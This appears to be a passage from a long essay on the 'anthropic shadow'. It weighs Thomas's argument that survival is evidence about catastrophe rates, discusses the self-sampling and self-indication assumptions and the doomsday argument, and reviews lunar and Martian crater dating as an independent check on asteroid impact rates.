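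It remains to show that Jack should end up with the same estimate as Jill. Jill has to find out that no eruption was fatal. Jack also relies on facts he had to learn, even if he seems to know this without looking. One of those facts is that he lives on Earth at all, since for all he could have known beforehand, he might have been Jill. Suppose that both now learn the full history of both planets, including that Jack and Jill exist, but neither knows which of the two they are. Jack then has only to learn that he is Jack. Whatever the eruption rate, he would be either Jack or Jill, so learning which one he is favours no rate over any other.

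### Fishing nets and centenarians

It matters here that Jill studies Earth in particular and would have noticed if it had died. Suppose instead that she searches thousands of planets, all with the same eruption rate, until she finds one with people on it. She will probably find one even if eruptions are very common, so she can learn little from its people's survival. Thomas thinks the shadow seems plausible because we tend to compare Earth with samples like this, which someone picked for having survived.

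In one example, Sarah fishes in a pond with a net that has six-inch holes. She catches only fish longer than six inches, which tells her little or nothing about whether the pond has smaller ones. Earth's record seems similar, since it could not have shown us an eruption that wiped out our ancestors.

The conclusion about Sarah assumes that the size of the holes has nothing to do with the fish in this pond. Suppose instead that somebody designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, and that Sarah knows this. The large holes are then good evidence that there are no small fish. She could not have caught a small fish in either version, so what matters is whether the holes are themselves evidence about the pond. For Jack, the fact corresponding to the size of the holes is that people have lasted until his generation. This is evidence about eruptions, because people would probably not have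 lasted if fatal eruptions were common.

In the other example, David looks for ten people aged 100 who follow a Mediterranean diet. All of them have lived for a century without a fatal heart attack, but this is not evidence that the diet is good for the heart, because he was looking for centenarians and would probably have found ten even if the diet were quite unhealthy. If he had chosen ten young people on the diet at random and all of them had lived to 100, their survival would be strong evidence for the diet. Looking for centenarians is like the newcomer finding a fund in a directory of survivors, while choosing people when they are young is like the investor picking a fund on the day it opens.

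Thomas does not claim that Jack's situation is exactly like the second version, since nobody chose Jack's planet in advance and then waited to see what would happen to it. The example shows only that survival is sometimes evidence and sometimes not. Jack's survival alone therefore does not settle the question, which is why Thomas needs the comparison with Jill.

### Whether Wald's bombers are like the centenarians

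Thomas does not mention Wald, but the same question applies to Wald's bombers. Anyone who looks only at the planes that came back is in much the same position as David with his centenarians. In Wald's first example, the 380 returning planes had 102 hits, or 0.27 each. He estimated that the 20 missing planes had taken about 32 hits, which raises the average for the whole raid to 0.34. Counting only the returning planes therefore underestimates how often planes were hit, just as survivors on violent planets find too few eruptions.

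Wald avoided this problem by also counting the missing planes. An analyst who ignored them would make the same kind of mistake as the geologists who condition on survival.

A closer parallel to Jill would be a mechanic who picks one bomber at random before its first mission and follows what happens to it. Suppose he knows each hit has a 90 percent chance of bringing it down. After 110 missions the plane is still flying, having been hit once on each of ten missions. The mechanic would have known if it had been lost, so he can count its survival as evidence. He estimates that the plane has a 1 in 11 chance of being hit on each mission, and its survival gives him no reason to raise this to 1 in 2.

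The crew of that bomber know the same facts as the mechanic, but they would not be there to consider them if the plane had been shot down. Thomas's argument about Jack and Jill implies that the crew should make the same estimate as the mechanic. A general who searches a fleet of many thousands for the plane with the most missions would be wrong to make that estimate, because some plane is bound to have the longest record.

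The bombers are also a less helpful comparison because the officers in the popular story misjudged how deadly a hit was in each part of the plane, while the anthropic shadow is mainly about how often catastrophes happen. Jack is assumed to know how deadly eruptions are, so he does not have to estimate this, as Wald did for hits.

### Recalculating the published limits

Thomas applies his argument to both published limits that allow for observer selection. If every species needs at least 190,000 years to produce observers, the correction by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues counts only the last 10,000 years of our history as evidence. Thomas objects that this takes our survival through the first 190,000 years as given, although a species in a dangerous world would probably not have survived that long.

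At an extinction rate of 6.9 × 10⁻⁵ a year, or about 1 in 14,000, the chance of surviving the first 190,000 years is about 2 in a million, and the chance of surviving the next 10,000 is about one half. The correction uses only the second probability. Multiplying the two gives one in a million for the whole 200,000 years, the same as in the calculation without the correction.

The same thing happens however long the wait is and however much it varies between species. The probability of our evidence is the chance that humans survive for 200,000 years, multiplied by the chance that they have become observers by then if they survive. Thomas assumes that the second chance does not depend on the extinction rate. It therefore cancels when we compare rates, and the limits of 1 in 14,000 and 1 in 87,000 do not change. This assumption might be wrong. If danger slowed the growth of knowledge, our having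 become observers would be further evidence against high extinction rates, but if danger sped it up, the limits would be somewhat looser.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues give the example of a species that could evolve only after 10 million years without asteroid impacts. Its members would find a quiet period of that length in their past whatever the true rate of impacts. Thomas replies that the species would have to discover this requirement through biology and geology. Its members could then infer that there had been no impacts for 10 million years, which would be good evidence that impacts are rare.

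Tegmark and Bostrom used only the date of Earth's formation to set their limit on vacuum decay. Thomas uses the evidence they set aside, that no such event has happened here in the 13.7 billion years since the Big Bang. If τ is the typical interval between events, the chance of seeing none in that time is e^(−13.7/τ), which falls to 5 percent when τ is about 4.5 billion years. The lower limit on τ at 95 percent confidence therefore rises from 2.5 to 4.5 billion years. The date of Earth's formation adds nothing to this, because he treats the time a planet takes to form as independent of the rate of vacuum decay.

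At 99.9 percent confidence, the same method gives about 2 billion years instead of 1.1 billion. Accepting Thomas's argument therefore changes the limit on vacuum decay by less than a factor of two. It can matter much more for human extinction, where a long minimum wait would loosen the limits twentyfold or remove them.

### Objections and replies

Crisford (2022) had already argued in *Against Anthropic Shadow* that the two effects cancel. In Crisford's version, a catastrophe kills no one but may turn the sky permanently from blue to green. People who still see a blue sky have probably had fewer catastrophes than average. But a blue sky is also evidence that catastrophes are rare, so these people can estimate the rate from their record and ignore the colour of the sky.

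The statistician Jonas Moss objected in the comments that people can never observe a world in which they do not exist, so they should always condition on their own survival. Crisford replied with a case about two guns, one that fires 999 times in 1,000 and one that fires once in 1,000. Someone picks a gun at random, plays Russian roulette with it and survives. If the player learns nothing from surviving about which gun it is, there is no reason to prefer keeping it for a second round. But players who keep the same gun have about an even chance of surviving both rounds, while players who swap have about a 1 in 1,000 chance, since they must use the dangerous gun once. Moss accepted that it looked incoherent to condition on survival when estimating the risk but not when acting on it, and he later withdrew his original argument. He was still uncomfortable with the idea that we could have observed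 our own non-existence.

When Eli Rose posted a link to Thomas's paper on the Effective Altruism Forum in September 2024, Will Howard raised a related objection about decisions. In Howard's game, a player repeatedly draws balls from a jar and loses if one is red. After surviving several rounds, the player must either draw once more or accept a 10 percent chance of losing. Everyone who gets this far has seen no red balls, so anyone who learns from experience will think the jar is safe and draw again, even if it is full of red balls. Howard concluded that players should distrust their experience.

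Suppose that half of the jars have 5 percent red balls and half have 25 percent, and that 10,000 people play 20 rounds each. About 1,792 players with the safer jars survive, but only about 16 with the more dangerous ones. If all the survivors draw again, about 94 lose. If they all take the fixed risk instead, about 181 do. Learning from experience is still the better policy, because it misleads only the 16 or so survivors with dangerous jars. Howard reached the same conclusion the next day after writing a simulation, and withdrew the objection.

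The blogger Scott Alexander drew a comparison with planets unfit for life. Perhaps 99.9 percent of planets cannot support life, for instance because they are too close to their stars. We live on one that can, but we shouldn't conclude that habitable planets are common, because we could not have found ourselves on any other kind. Alexander asked why, if observer selection makes us overestimate how common good conditions are, it wouldn't also make us underestimate how common disasters are.

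A commenter named Trammell replied that long survival is evidence about our own planet, not about planets in general. It shows that Earth has a suitable atmosphere and that deadly eruptions are rare here. Suppose only one planet in a thousand is calm, with an eruption rate of 1/11, and the rest have a rate of 1/2. After 110 periods, almost everyone still alive would be on a calm planet, because the inhabitants of calm planets are 3 × 10²⁴ times as likely to survive, which far outweighs calm planets being outnumbered 999 to 1. These survivors would be right to think their own planet is calm but wrong to think most planets are. To predict Earth's future, we need only the rate on Earth.

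This reply is weaker if the same rate applies everywhere, as it presumably would for vacuum decay. With enough planets, or enough separate regions of space, there will be survivors somewhere whatever the rate is. Crisford had considered this possibility in 2022 and found that it would bring back the anthropic shadow only if we also compare ourselves with a very narrow reference class, observers at the same point in their planet's history. That point is hard to define for aliens, since it could be 4.5 billion years after their planet formed, 3.7 billion years after life began or 100,000 years after they developed language.

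Alexander decided that the shadow might still be real on this view, but only with assumptions about as strange as those behind other puzzles about observers. Trammell doubted it, because it would require a rule that probably nobody has defended.

Alexander had also asked whether Thomas was relying on the self-indication assumption, the rule that our existence favours hypotheses with more observers. Trammell answered by imagining a world with one observer in its first year and, if it survives, one more in its second. The risk of destruction after the first year is either 1/2 or 1/10, with equal probability. The observer in the second year should give the higher risk a probability of 5/14, or about 36 percent, because the chances of surviving under the two risks are in the ratio of 5 to 9. The self-sampling assumption, the rule that we should reason as if drawn at random from all actual observers,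 gives the same answer. If the shadow were real in its extreme form, the observer would learn nothing from the world's survival and the probability would still be 50 percent.

Lukas Finnveden pointed out that the two rules give different answers if there are two such planets. The self-sampling assumption gives 38.5 percent, while the other rule still gives 35.7 percent. Trammell did not think this small gap should be called an anthropic shadow. He attributed it to the *doomsday argument*, which holds that humanity is likely to end sooner than we would otherwise think, because we would be surprisingly early if many more people were still to come. Finnveden found this explanation persuasive.

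No one seems to have published a direct reply to Thomas. The forum's entry on the anthropic shadow, last edited in July 2022, still describes it as a real bias and credits Ćirković and colleagues with a model that corrects for it. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, approach observer selection from astronomy and, like Thomas, treat existence as evidence. They imagine a computer simulation in which living beings may or may not arise. If none arise, the program reports that; otherwise, it returns the details of one chosen at random. Getting a being at all is informative because the program could have reported that none arose.

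Their method also divides by the total number of observers, since any one observer is less likely to be picked from a larger group. In the example with 110 periods and one person per generation, a calm planet would last about 11 more generations on average and a violent one about one more. Dividing by the total changes the odds between the two rates by less than a tenth, which is negligible when the other evidence favours the calm planet by 4 × 10¹⁸ to 1.

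## Whether our own existence is evidence about the risk

Thomas and the believers in the anthropic shadow disagree about whether people may use their own existence as evidence or must take it as given. Philosophers often test their views on this with a story from John Leslie's 1989 book *Universes*. Fifty expert marksmen fire at a prisoner, and all of them miss. The prisoner wonders whether they missed on purpose.

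One reaction is that the prisoner has very good reason to wonder why he survived. Suppose each marksman, when trying to hit him, misses one time in a hundred. All fifty would then miss by chance in one of every 10¹⁰⁰ executions, whereas marksmen who had agreed to miss would do so every time. Even if the prisoner had thought the chance of an agreement was one in a billion, he should now be almost certain that there was one, or that something similar happened, such as the guns being loaded with blanks.

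The other reaction is that his survival needs no explanation. If the marksmen had hit him, he would not be there to think about it, so he was bound to find himself alive whatever they intended.

The entry on fine-tuning in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces reasoning of this second sort to Elliott Sober, who was discussing whether a designer had set the constants of physics to suit life. Sober treats our existence as background knowledge. Given that we exist, the constants must suit life, with or without a designer, so the fact that they do is not evidence either way. On this view, the prisoner has no more reason to suspect the marksmen than he had before they fired. Leslie and several later philosophers think this is plainly wrong.

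Weisberg, one of these critics, argued that Sober puts too much into the background knowledge. The prisoner does know in advance that *if* he observes anything afterwards, he will be alive. The selection effect amounts to no more than this conditional, which leaves his chance of being alive at 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ if the marksmen were aiming at him. Sober also includes the fact that the prisoner *is* alive, which the prisoner has only just learned. Another critic, Kotzen, recommends treating what we know about how we came to observe something as part of the evidence instead of as background.

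But the prisoner was alive before the shots, so he could work out his chance of surviving and then see what happened. Nobody was around before life began on Earth to forecast its history. To treat our existence as evidence in the same way, we have to imagine someone who does not yet know that conditions are right for life, and ask what they would expect. Monton endorses this approach, but points out that such a person would have to be unaware of their own existence, at least for a while.

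The dispute continues in *Does the Actuality of Life Favor Many Actual Histories?* (2026), which argues that the existence of life supports theories with many real histories, such as the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. It concedes that the argument fails for anyone who takes life as given from the start.

Oddly, Ćirković did not take our existence as given. In his model with P and Q, the evidence is "the fact of our existence at the present epoch", and it lowers the probability that an eruption happened from 0.5 to about 0.09. He assumes that P is known. If we are unsure whether P is 0.1 or 0.9, and Q is 0.1, then our chance of existing is 0.91 if P is 0.1 and 0.19 if P is 0.9, so our existence favours the lower rate by nearly 5 to 1. It is hard to see why our existence should be evidence about whether an eruption happened but not about how likely eruptions are.

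### Two rules for reasoning about one's own existence

Philosophers have proposed general rules for answering such questions consistently. The two best known treat each person as if picked at random from a group of observers, but they differ on which observers the group includes.

In *Anthropic Bias* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the *self-sampling assumption* (SSA), under which I treat myself as a random draw from the actual observers, past, present and future, in my reference class. SSA does not specify that class, which might be all humans, all intelligent beings or some narrower group.

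Under the *self-indication assumption* (SIA), I reason as if I were drawn at random from all *possible* observers, weighted by how probable their worlds are. I have twice as many chances to exist in a world with twice as many observers, so my existence is two-to-one evidence for that world over one with half as many.

Suppose a planet faces one great danger. On one hypothesis it has a 90 percent chance of surviving, and on the other a 1 percent chance. We start out thinking the two hypotheses equally likely. A billion people live before the danger, and if the planet survives, another billion live after it. This is the only inhabited planet, and we find ourselves living after the danger. How likely should we now think each hypothesis is?

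Under SSA, we first weight each kind of world by its probability and then draw an observer from it. The probability that the planet is safe and survives is 0.5 × 0.9, or 0.45, and half of its people live after the danger, which gives 0.225. For a risky planet that survives, the calculation is 0.5 × 0.01 × 0.5, or 0.0025. The odds are 90 to 1 in favor of the safe hypothesis, so the risky hypothesis has a probability of 1 in 91, or about 1.1 percent.

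Under SIA, worlds with more people count for more. This makes the risky hypothesis less than 50 percent probable even before we learn the date, because risky planets usually lose their second billion people. The average population is 1.9 billion under the safe hypothesis and 1.01 billion under the risky one, so the risky hypothesis starts at about 35 percent. Once we learn that we live after the danger, the odds are again 90 to 1 in favor of the safe hypothesis, because it has 90 times as many possible people living then.

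An online essay calculates this for the Cold War, assuming a 99 percent chance of extinction if the latent risk of nuclear war was high and 10 percent if it was low. It also includes worlds without a Cold War. People who know they are living after one can rule those worlds out, and under both rules the probability of high risk falls to 1.1 percent. The essay also mentions that a nuclear war would probably leave some survivors, who would rebuild. If such wars were very likely, most people living after the Cold War period would find the remains of one in their past, and we do not.

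The two rules agree here because every world that fits the evidence has the same population, 2 billion. They give different answers when a safe planet is also likely to have a longer future. Suppose that 10 billion people will live after the danger on a safe planet but only 1 billion on a risky one, and that we are among the first billion of them. SIA still gives 90 to 1. Under SSA the odds fall to about 16 to 1, because finding ourselves so early would be more surprising in the larger population.

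### How the shadow comes back

Now suppose many inhabited planets all face the same danger with the same chance of survival. The result under SSA then depends on the reference class. If the class contains everyone, before and after the danger, about 47 percent of observers live after it on the safe hypothesis and about 1 percent on the risky one, so finding ourselves after the danger is still strong evidence of safety.

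If the reference class contains only people who live after the danger, every member finds that their planet has survived. With enough planets, some will survive under either hypothesis, so our survival is not evidence for one over the other. For example, if about 900 of 1,000 planets survive under one hypothesis and about 10 under the other, a random survivor observes the same thing in both cases.

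| Inhabited planets | Odds for the safe hypothesis under SIA | Under SSA, everyone in the class | Under SSA, only survivors in the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 to 1 | 90 to 1 | 90 to 1 |
| 10 | 90 to 1 | 52 to 1 | 10 to 1 |
| 100 | 90 to 1 | 48 to 1 | 1.6 to 1 |
| 1,000 | 90 to 1 | 48 to 1 | 1 to 1 |

Even the narrow class gives 90 to 1 when there is only one planet, because on the risky hypothesis there would probably be no survivors. Bostrom makes the same point about the origin of life. If intelligent life would have arisen somewhere whether or not it arises easily, its appearance on Earth can't show which is true. But if a hypothesis makes intelligent life so improbable that we should expect it nowhere in the cosmos, our existence is evidence against that hypothesis.

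Bostrom imagines asking all the aliens in the cosmos by telepathy whether intelligent life evolved on their planets. They would all say yes, but we would not learn how often intelligent life evolves unless we knew both how many had replied and how many planets there were. Likewise, we could not learn from a poll of survivors how many planets had lost all life.

The anthropic shadow therefore requires very many inhabited planets and a reference class limited to survivors, and Ćirković and colleagues did not spell out either assumption. The planets must also share the same rate of catastrophe. If each planet's chance of survival were instead set independently, with 90 percent and 1 percent equally likely, 90 out of every 91 survivors would be on the safer planets, and every column of the table would show odds of 90 to 1. So the choice of rule matters most for hazards that depend on physical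 laws and much less for those that depend on a particular planet's geology.

Some philosophers, including Hacking and White, hold that we need to explain why intelligent life evolved on *this* planet, not why it evolved on whatever planet we happened to be on. If we describe survival in the same way, the number of other planets doesn't matter. The probability that this planet survived is 90 percent or 1 percent regardless, as in the top row of the table. Thomas's Jill, who studies Earth in particular, has evidence of this kind. Bostrom rejects this description. He thinks that if another planet had survived instead of ours, its inhabitants would be asking the question, and they would make the same mistake if they took their own planet to be special.

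### Planning ahead

Writers on internet forums have raised a different objection, that people who believe in the anthropic shadow cannot stick to their own plans. In one example, a coin is equally likely to be fair or to have tails on both sides. Before each flip, a player states the probability of heads, and a friend receives a prize that grows with the accuracy of the forecast. If the coin lands heads, the player dies, but the friend keeps the prize.

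Suppose 256 people play, half of them with each kind of coin. After seven flips, all 128 players with double-tailed coins are alive, along with an average of one of the 128 with fair coins. One survivor in 129 therefore has a fair coin, so the right forecast of heads on the eighth flip is half of that, or 1 in 258. Someone who refuses to count survival as evidence still thinks the coin is as likely to be fair as not, and forecasts 1 in 4.

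Before the game, a player who wanted the friend to do well would leave instructions to say 1 in 258 after seven tails. Someone who believes in the shadow will ignore those instructions after seven tails and say 1 in 4, even though the instructions already covered this case. With a maximum prize of 1,000 and the usual scoring rule, which deducts the square of the error, this lowers the friend's prize by an average of about 30 per game begun.

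This doesn't depend on players dying. We could change the rules so that a player who flips heads survives but can do nothing afterward. Nobody would then be missing from the group of players, but the friend's prizes would be the same, so the best plan would be too. If the best plan ignores the shadow in one version, it must ignore it in the other.

The same reasoning applies to a particle collider that keeps breaking down. Suppose each attempt to start it has a 1 percent chance of failing for ordinary reasons, and the first three attempts all fail. Three failures in a row have a one in a million chance whether the collider is deadly or not, so someone who planned for this outcome in advance would learn nothing about the danger from seeing it. A believer in the anthropic shadow could instead argue that the collider is almost certainly deadly, because anyone still alive is certain to have seen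 three failures if it destroys the world, but has only a one in a million chance of seeing them if it is harmless. After fifty failures, the person who planned in advance should start to suspect a cause such as sabotage, which would also make them expect a fifty-first.

This objection to the shadow is persuasive for dangers that arise during the lifetime of the person assessing them. It is weaker for catastrophes millions of years ago, because nobody existed then to make a plan, and a defender of the shadow can deny that we are bound by one we might have made before we existed. Applying the objection to Earth's distant past requires imagining a planner outside it, as in Thomas's example of Jill.

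### What a surviving player can use

According to one defence of the shadow, survival may change what we believe but cannot help us decide what to do. The argument uses a game in which a player fires a six-chamber revolver at an antique vase, spinning the drum before each shot. The player wins a reward each time the chamber is empty, and the game ends when a bullet breaks the vase. The player can stop at any time and take the vase, but does not know how many bullets are in the gun.

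Suppose the gun is equally likely to have one bullet or five, and each empty chamber pays $100. A player who keeps firing until the vase breaks will win $500 on average with one bullet and $20 with five. The average is $260, so if the vase is worth $200, it is better to keep firing. After one empty chamber, the probability that the gun has only one bullet rises from 1/2 to 5/6, and the expected further winnings rise to $420. The player becomes more confident and keeps firing, as they would have anyway. This also happens when the gun has five bullets, so the player gets no warning before the vase breaks.

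If the vase is worth $300, the player takes it at once and never learns anything about the gun. So in this game, evidence from survival never leads anyone to change course, because only people who have already decided to play get that evidence, and it encourages them to continue.

This holds only if the player was free to quit at the start. Suppose the player is forced to fire once at the $300 vase and the chamber is empty. The expected winnings are now $420, so surviving the shot has changed the best choice from stopping to firing again. Our own position is more like this one, since our ancestors did not choose to live on a planet with volcanoes. Survival can also be useful evidence if the odds may change during the game. If someone might be adding bullets between rounds, a player who ignores the fact that the vase is still intact will tend to stop too early.

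A second version of the game gives more support to the anthropic shadow. Three of the six chambers are loaded, but an unknown share of the cartridges are blanks, which go off without harming the vase. A surviving player has seen only empty chambers and harmless bangs, and the ratio between them is some evidence about the danger. Someone who has heard very few bangs might suspect that most of the cartridges are real, since real ones end the game.

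We can test that suspicion with 1,024 players whose cartridges are all real and 1,024 whose cartridges are all blanks. After ten rounds, on average, one player in the first group is still in the game and has seen ten empty chambers. Everyone in the second group is still playing, and on average one of them has also seen ten empty chambers. So a player with this record is equally likely to be in either group and has learned nothing about whether the cartridges are real. A player who takes survival as given would wrongly conclude that real cartridges are 1,024 times as probable as blanks.

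Taking survival as given does work for the survivors of one particular gun. If half the cartridges are blanks, a player still in the game after 100 rounds will typically have heard about 33 bangs and seen 67 empty chambers. Taking survival as given, the best estimate of the share of blanks is 33/67, or 49 percent, which is almost exactly right, while the ordinary method gives close to 100 percent. But only about 3 players in 10 trillion last 100 rounds with such a gun. If every share of blanks was equally likely at the outset, nearly everyone with this record has a gun loaded almost entirely with blanks, just as nearly everyone who finds ten eruptions is on a calm planet.

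### The doomsday argument

The shadow is easy to confuse with Leslie's version of the doomsday argument, which also draws a gloomy conclusion from our existence. That argument starts from *birth rank*, a person's place in the order of all human births. Suppose there will be either a billion or a trillion humans in total, with equal probability, and my birth rank is somewhere in the first billion. Under SSA, with all humans in the reference class, the chance of having exactly my rank is one in a billion in the small world and one in a trillion in the large one. My rank therefore favours the small world, and an early end for humanity, by 1,000 to 1. Unlike the shadow, this argument doesn't depend on catastrophes missing from the past, and it concerns how many people are still to come rather than how often disasters happen. SIA cancels it exactly, because the large world has 1,000 times as many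 observers to begin with. The fall from 90 to 48 in the table's third column is a small effect of the same kind.

Simpson (2016), in *Apocalypse Now?*, tries to revive the doomsday argument in a form that survives SIA. A universe can have a large total population because each planet has many people or because there are many planets with few people each. People with low birth ranks are a larger share of the total when there are many small planets, so a preference for large totals need not favour a long future for any one planet. Simpson concludes that humanity faces a risk of global catastrophe of about 0.2 percent a year, or 18 percent over a century. This result relies on treating the total number of observers as independent of how many live on each planet. If the number of inhabited planets is the independent quantity instead, SIA cancels the doomsday argument again. Sober, in *An Empirical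 Critique of Two Versions of the Doomsday Argument*, argues that the assumption that we are a random draw from all humans is an empirical claim about how our observations came about, and needs testing like any other.

### What each rule costs

SIA removes both the anthropic shadow and the doomsday argument, but it has an unwelcome consequence that Bostrom illustrated with the *Presumptuous Philosopher*. Physicists have narrowed the possibilities down to two theories that the evidence supports equally. One implies that the universe contains a trillion trillion observers, and the other implies a trillion times as many. The physicists are about to run a cheap experiment to decide between them, but a philosopher who accepts SIA tells them not to bother, because the theory with more observers is already a trillion times as probable. Even if the result favoured the theory with fewer observers by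 a million to one, the philosopher would still back the other by a million to one.

SIA favours worlds with many people in our position, however they got there. If a universe where planets have a 1 percent chance of surviving has 90 times as many planets as one where they have a 90 percent chance, the two contain equally many survivors. Our existence is then no evidence for the safer universe. The odds of 90 to 1 hold only if danger and the number of planets are unrelated.

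Ćirković rejects SIA, which its supporters offer mainly as a way to avoid the doomsday argument. In *Is Many Likelier than Few?* he examines the arguments for it and finds them unconvincing. Rejecting SIA lets him keep the anthropic shadow, but only if he uses a version of SSA with the narrow reference class.

SSA also leads to overconfidence. Suppose I am the only person in existence and a fair coin is about to be tossed. If it lands heads, a million more people will be created, and if it lands tails, nobody else will. If the reference class includes everyone, SSA implies odds of about a million to one on tails, because heads would make me a surprisingly early member of a large population. This conflicts with the principle, which Thomas relies on, that known chances should guide belief. It even suggests that I could make a falling boulder swerve by resolving to create a trillion people if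 it did not.

The more serious problem for the debate about risk is the reference class. With 1,000 planets, widening the class from survivors to everyone changes the odds from 1:1 to 48:1, and SSA alone gives no reason to prefer either class. Bostrom holds that such conclusions deserve scientific respect only if they hold for a reasonable range of classes. He faults the doomsday argument for failing this standard, and the anthropic shadow fails it too. Brewer and colleagues suggest that some inferences about the evolution of intelligence may not depend on how broadly we categorize ourselves, but that cannot be true when people enter a category only by surviving.

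Simpson thinks any reference class is harmless as long as people don't choose it after seeing the result. His example ranks people by the latitude of their birthplace. Someone born in Scotland can use their rank among Scots, Europeans or everyone on Earth to make a reasonable estimate of how many people in that class were born further north. But if they count only people born between the Mediterranean and their own birthplace, and chose that sea because it is close, they will wrongly conclude that few people live to the north. Simpson says that counting only people born since the invention of nuclear weapons makes the same error in time. This objection also seems to apply to a class of people whose planet has survived a particular catastrophe, because its members choose the catastrophe by looking back at what they have survived.

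## Catastrophe rates measured where our survival makes no difference

The choice of reference class matters most when our survival is the only evidence about a danger. We could avoid this problem by using a record that would look the same whether or not life on Earth had survived, as test firing with dummy bullets would have done for Wald.

Such a record lets us test whether our survival has biased the history we see on Earth. If it has, other places exposed to the same danger should show a higher rate of disasters than Earth does. The gap could be as much as tenfold for a rare disaster that people survive one time in ten. If the rates match, both sides of the argument about the anthropic shadow can use the measured rate without settling their dispute.

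Asteroid impacts are the easiest hazard to test this way. The same population of objects hits the Earth and the Moon, and the Moon has no rain or moving continents to remove its craters. For every impact on the Moon, about 20 of the same size or larger hit the Earth, because the Earth is a bigger target with stronger gravity.

### Dating craters on the Moon

In 2010, Ćirković and colleagues did not use the Moon to estimate impact rates, both because few of its craters had been precisely dated and because most of its large craters came from a period of heavy bombardment about 4.0 to 3.8 billion years ago, which is a poor guide to normal times.

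Planetary scientists usually date a lunar surface by counting the small craters on it. A lava plain starts out smooth and collects craters as it ages, and rocks that spacecraft bring back show what age a given count corresponds to. China's Chang'e-5 probe, for example, landed on a plain with 0.068 craters per square kilometre that are wider than 400 metres, and its samples are about 2 billion years old. If craters form at a constant rate, a plain with half as many is about 1 billion years old. The method also works for a large crater, because the impact spreads a fresh layer of debris around it, which then collects small craters. Terada, Morota and Kato (2020) used such counts in *Asteroid shower on the Earth-Moon system immediately before the Cryogenian period* to date 59 lunar craters about 20 kilometres wide or more. Eight of them seem to have formed together, about 800 million years ago.

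Samples from a later probe, Chang'e-6, have raised doubts about the assumption of a constant rate. They come from 2.8-billion-year-old lava on the far side of the Moon and date from a gap, between 3.2 and 2.0 billion years ago, for which nobody had rocks. Crater counts had suggested an age of about 2.4 billion years for the region, according to *Lunar farside volcanism 2.8 billion years ago from Chang'e-6 basalts*. Xie and Li (2026), in *A possible impact lull in the middle of the Eratosthenian period*, counted 0.044 craters per square kilometre there, which is fewer than on the younger Chang'e-5 plain and less than half the 0.095 that a constant rate would have produced.

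Xie and Li propose that impacts fell to about a tenth of their usual rate sometime between 2.8 and 2.0 billion years ago. They concede that a constant rate would also fit if the Chang'e-5 lava were about 30 percent weaker, since the same impacts would then have made larger craters. The craters they studied are mostly less than a kilometre wide, so any lull was in impacts far too small to threaten a species.

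The second reason for ignoring the Moon has also weakened. In *The bombardment history on the lunar farside*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) dated impact-melted rocks from Chang'e-6 to between about 4.33 and 1.13 billion years ago. Their co-author Fred Jourdan, in Open Forum's *Tales from the dark side*, describes "a long decline in asteroid impacts" instead of one great bombardment. Besides, a comparison with Earth's surviving craters needs only the last few hundred million years, long after the early bombardment ended.

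### A rise in impacts 290 million years ago

Mazrouei, Ghent and colleagues (2019), in *Earth and Moon impact flux increased at the end of the Paleozoic*, dated lunar craters by the boulders around them. A large impact throws up rocks, which tiny meteorites and temperature swings between day and night slowly break down. Rocks stay warm at night for longer than dust does, so a heat sensor on NASA's Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter can detect them. The team calibrated the method with nine craters of known age. On their curve, the share of ground that boulders cover in the rockiest parts of the debris halves each time the age quadruples, from about 3.3 percent after 100 million years to 1.7 percent after 400 million. After about a billion years, too few boulders remain to stand out.

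"Earth and Moon impact flux increased at the end of the Paleozoic" (2019) dates 111 lunar craters at least 10 kilometres wide. Fifty-six were younger than 290 million years and 55 were older, although the older group had more than twice as long to accumulate. After adding 38 craters on Earth, the paper estimates that the impact rate rose by a factor of 2.6 about 290 million years ago, with a 95 percent range of 1.7 to 4.7. It suggests that one or more large asteroids broke up and sent fragments toward Earth and the Moon. The lunar craters alone show only that the rate rose by a factor of at least 1.4 at some time between 770 and 220 million years ago.

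Hergarten, Wulf and Kenkmann (2019), in *Comment on "Earth and Moon impact flux increased at the end of the Paleozoic"*, argued that the crater data did not require a rise in the impact rate. A constant rate could produce the ages of Earth's craters if erosion were faster in some places than in others. An exponential curve through the nine calibration craters fitted about as well as the original curve and showed no rise on the Moon.

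Mazrouei (2019) and the same co-authors replied that erosion as fast as their critics assumed would have left at most 0.2 percent of Earth's 20-to-30-kilometre craters after 290 million years, but 5 of the 16 known craters of that size are older than that. They also calculated that the exponential curve was 250 times less likely than their own, given the ages of the calibration craters. However, the lunar craters alone favour a rise by only 6 to 1. The odds reach 100 to 1 only when Earth's craters are included, and theirs is the record whose reliability is in question.

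Craters on Mars provide another check. Lagain, Kreslavsky and colleagues (2021), in *Has the impact flux of small and large asteroids varied through time*, dated 521 large craters by using software to count the small craters on the debris around them. Of the large craters, 32 formed in the last 300 million years and 17 in the 300 million before that. The number nearly doubled, but impacts at a constant rate would produce ages at least this uneven about one time in nine, so Lagain and colleagues conclude that the rate was most likely constant.

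They also point out a weakness in dating by crater counts. Suppose one surface collects craters at a steady rate, while another collects them twice as fast for half the time and then not at all. Both end up with the same number. Counting small craters can reveal an increase in large impacts relative to small ones, but not an increase in both together. This affects the boulder method too, because it was calibrated with ages from crater counts.

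The doubling or tripling is therefore unconfirmed. Even if it is real, the rate rose towards the present, whereas the anthropic shadow should make Earth's record seem to get safer.

### Comparing the Earth with the Moon

The simplest comparison between craters on the Moon and the Earth shows a gap that looks alarming. Twenty lunar craters at least 20 kilometres wide have more exposed rock than Copernicus, which Apollo samples date to 800 million years ago, so they are probably younger than it. If the Earth receives 20 impacts for each one on the Moon, it should have had about 400 such impacts in the same period. Yet Mazrouei and colleagues could list only 38 dated craters of that size on the Earth, all from the last 650 million years.

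Most of the missing craters probably formed in places that could not preserve them. About 70 percent of the Earth's surface is under the sea, and the ocean floor sinks back into the mantle within about 200 million years. On land, 84 percent of the known large craters are on cratons, the old cores of the continents, where little has disturbed the rock.

A fairer comparison uses only the land that preserves craters well. From the last 100 million years of craters on such land, geologists estimate that 2.5 to 3 craters at least 20 kilometres wide form per million square kilometres per billion years. Mazrouei and co-authors translated this rate to the Moon and found that it would have produced 50 to 60 craters since the crater Copernicus formed, not 20. Earth's recent record therefore contains more impacts than the Moon's longer one would lead us to expect. If our survival had hidden many impacts,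 Earth's record should contain fewer than expected.

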